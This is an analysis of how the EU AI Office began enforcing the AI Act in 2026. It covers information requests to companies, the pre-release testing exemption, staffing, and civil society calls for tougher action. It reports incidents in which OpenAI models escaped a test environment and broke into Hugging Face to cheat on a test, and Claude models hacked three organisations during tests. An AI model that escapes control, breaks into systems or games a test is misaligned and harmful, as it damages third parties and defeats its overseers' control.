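Virkkunen did not name any recipients, so any unsourced list online is unconfirmed. She said some developers of advanced models did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. According to her, the copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

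The AI Office probably wrote to some companies outside the Code. It wrote to more than 30 companies, and the public list of signatories had 22 names, counting xAI, so at least nine recipients were not on the list. A few of those nine might be signatories that chose not to be named, but probably not all of them.

Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, could plausibly have received requests from the AI Office, because the AI Accountability Lab had found no training summary from them in early August and the Commission was writing to companies in Asia. Such a request may be why DeepSeek and Tencent had published their summaries by December, but the start of enforcement alone could have prompted them.

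Four signatories, including IBM, also had no known summary. If the Commission thinks they have general-purpose models, it had as much reason to write to them as to Alibaba. Signing the Code would not have helped them, because it does not cover the summary.

### Did signatories get lighter supervision?

There is no clear evidence that signatories got the lighter supervision the Commission had promised, but the requests do not break that promise. The Commission had said that it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code and that non-signatories might receive more requests, but it never said that signatories would receive none.

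Virkkunen's reason for leaving some developers out of the safety requests was close dialogue with them, not whether they had signed the code. Signatories are often in close dialogue because they send the AI Office reports and can meet it in the Signatory Taskforce. But the requests could also have left out a non-signatory that had volunteered detailed information, or included a signatory that had said little. Without the developers' names, outsiders can't tell how often either happened.

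Dialogue with signatories has not always been easy, and signing the code did not determine how readily a company would open its models to inspection. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission wanted access to the most advanced models of OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. The Decoder reported that talks were going better with OpenAI, which had approached the Commission on its own initiative. Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

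The copyright requests are easier to judge. The same criteria applied to both groups, and a company could avoid a request by publishing its summary and answering informal questions. A company that had followed the Copyright chapter would have had the practical advantage of a policy ready to show the AI Office, but it still had to reply to a request.

### What happened with OpenAI and Anthropic?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

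According to a report carried by Euronext, officials confirmed to reporters on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. One official added, "We will see also if we need to follow up more formally".

OpenAI went further than an informal briefing and filed a serious incident report, which Article 55 requires from providers of systemic-risk models. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required one in this case. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is not obvious that the break-in at Hugging Face had any of these. OpenAI may have reported it out of caution, or because it had promised to report incidents under the Code.

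The AI Office judged these voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by The Next Web. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

In late November, Uuk reported, citing the news site Rapporteur, that the Commission had asked for additional information on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

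These questions may not have been new. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports requests in October for much the same information, namely details of the breaches and whether they had hit any organisations based in the EU. The November news may describe a second round of requests or the October ones in more detail. Either way, the Commission was still trying to establish basic facts several months after the companies first told it about the incidents.

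Borak lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models had been involved in hacking incidents, but there is no public sign that the Commission has sent Meta similar follow-up questions. As far as the public record shows, the two companies that signed the Code have therefore faced more scrutiny over such incidents than Meta, which refused to sign.

The comparison suggests that signing the Code gives a company little protection once its models have attacked someone. It does not mean that the AI Office has been easier on Meta. The Office may have included Meta in the August requests, or questioned it later without anyone reporting it. The incidents may also have differed in seriousness.

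### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies' best legal defence may be that the incidents happened during tests. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web, lawyers quoted in the October coverage argued that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority.

People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing a model. A rule about risks from development would achieve little if everything a company did before release were exempt.

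The exemption also has limits. It ends when a model goes on the market, so it would be harder to use for a model that was already on sale. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models the company's flagship, which suggests it may already have been on sale. Article 2 also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. The models attacked real organisations, but neither company had meant to test them on those organisations, and an accidental escape probably doesn't count as that kind of test.

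The Commission seems to take the broader view. In its announcement of the new powers, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it listed AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address. But it did not say there that the rules apply to an unreleased model, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission may not need to win this argument in full. An escape during a test is also evidence of how well a company manages the risks of the models it already sells, and those models are clearly covered. So the AI Office can ask about a company's security and risk assessment in general without treating the test as a breach. Its question about what the companies changed after the incidents fits this approach.

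Timing also complicates a fine, because both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August, when the article on fines began to apply. Article 55 already bound them in July, but fining them for what happened then would invite the objection that the Commission is using a new power to punish past conduct. The Commission could more easily defend a case about weaknesses that continued after 2 August.

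The exemption is less useful as an excuse under the Code because signatories to the safety chapter promise to judge whether risks are acceptable both when they decide whether to continue developing a model and when they release it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't easily argue that their promises begin at release. To fine them, however, the Commission would still have to show that they broke the Act, not just the Code.

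### Does the AI Office have the staff and procedures it needs?

The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. Stan put the unit at 36 people in late July. The figures may differ because of their dates or how each source counted.

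A rough calculation gives an idea of the workload. Four signatories probably have a systemic-risk model, another four possibly do, and Meta probably does. If all nine do, a unit of 36 has four people for each company, before it looks at any Chinese developer:

36 ÷ 9 = 4

Those four would have to read the company's safety documents, follow each new release and investigate incidents. OpenAI or Google can assign far more people to a single model. The calculation is crude, because other parts of the AI Office do some of the work and ENISA helps with cybersecurity, but it shows why the office would rather rely on reports from companies than examine every model itself.

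In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most are academics, and they serve for two years. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, the day dpa-AFX reported the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a regular meeting on 23 November. The experts can help the AI Office interpret a company's answers, but they are advisers and do not replace full-time investigators.

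Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful with non-signatories, which do not send the regular reports that the Code requires.

On 12 October the Commission published draft procedural rules for certain investigations and invited comments until 9 November. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers, and that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years.

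This draft covers AI systems that the Commission now supervises directly, such as chatbots that a company builds on its own model and AI features in very large online platforms, rather than general-purpose models themselves. It might apply to an investigation of ChatGPT or Meta AI as a product, but not to one about whether the underlying model meets Article 55. Its rules are the same for signatories and non-signatories. The Commission planned to adopt it before the end of 2026, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December.

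### Has the Commission done enough?

Some civil society groups want the Commission to go further. In the November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to ensure that both the Act and the Code are fully enforced. In Uuk's summary, the groups wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with every step the Act allows, from evaluating models to fining companies and taking models off the market. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, supported the letter.

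The groups argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems had already attacked European IT systems after escaping human control. If the second claim is right, it strengthens the case for urgency. But the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU, so it may not have known how much damage Europe had suffered.

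The groups addressed the letter to the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, and the Commission does not seem to have replied publicly. Virkkunen had set out the Commission's general position in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, saying that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow them (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). According to Uuk, she has also warned that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international and likely to happen again, and the EU is seeking a global agreement on AI.

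The Commission's slow start is partly defensible, because it needs evidence to prove a breach and the dispute over testing is a good reason to prepare carefully. But it has had the power to evaluate models since August and is not known to have used it. A company's written answers are a poor substitute for examining a model that has already escaped once. With so few staff, the AI Office may also find it hard to run several evaluations at once.

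Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, although some headlines have described the requests as an investigation. If it opens proceedings as reported, its first publicly known formal cases under the rules for general-purpose models will be against companies that signed the Code.
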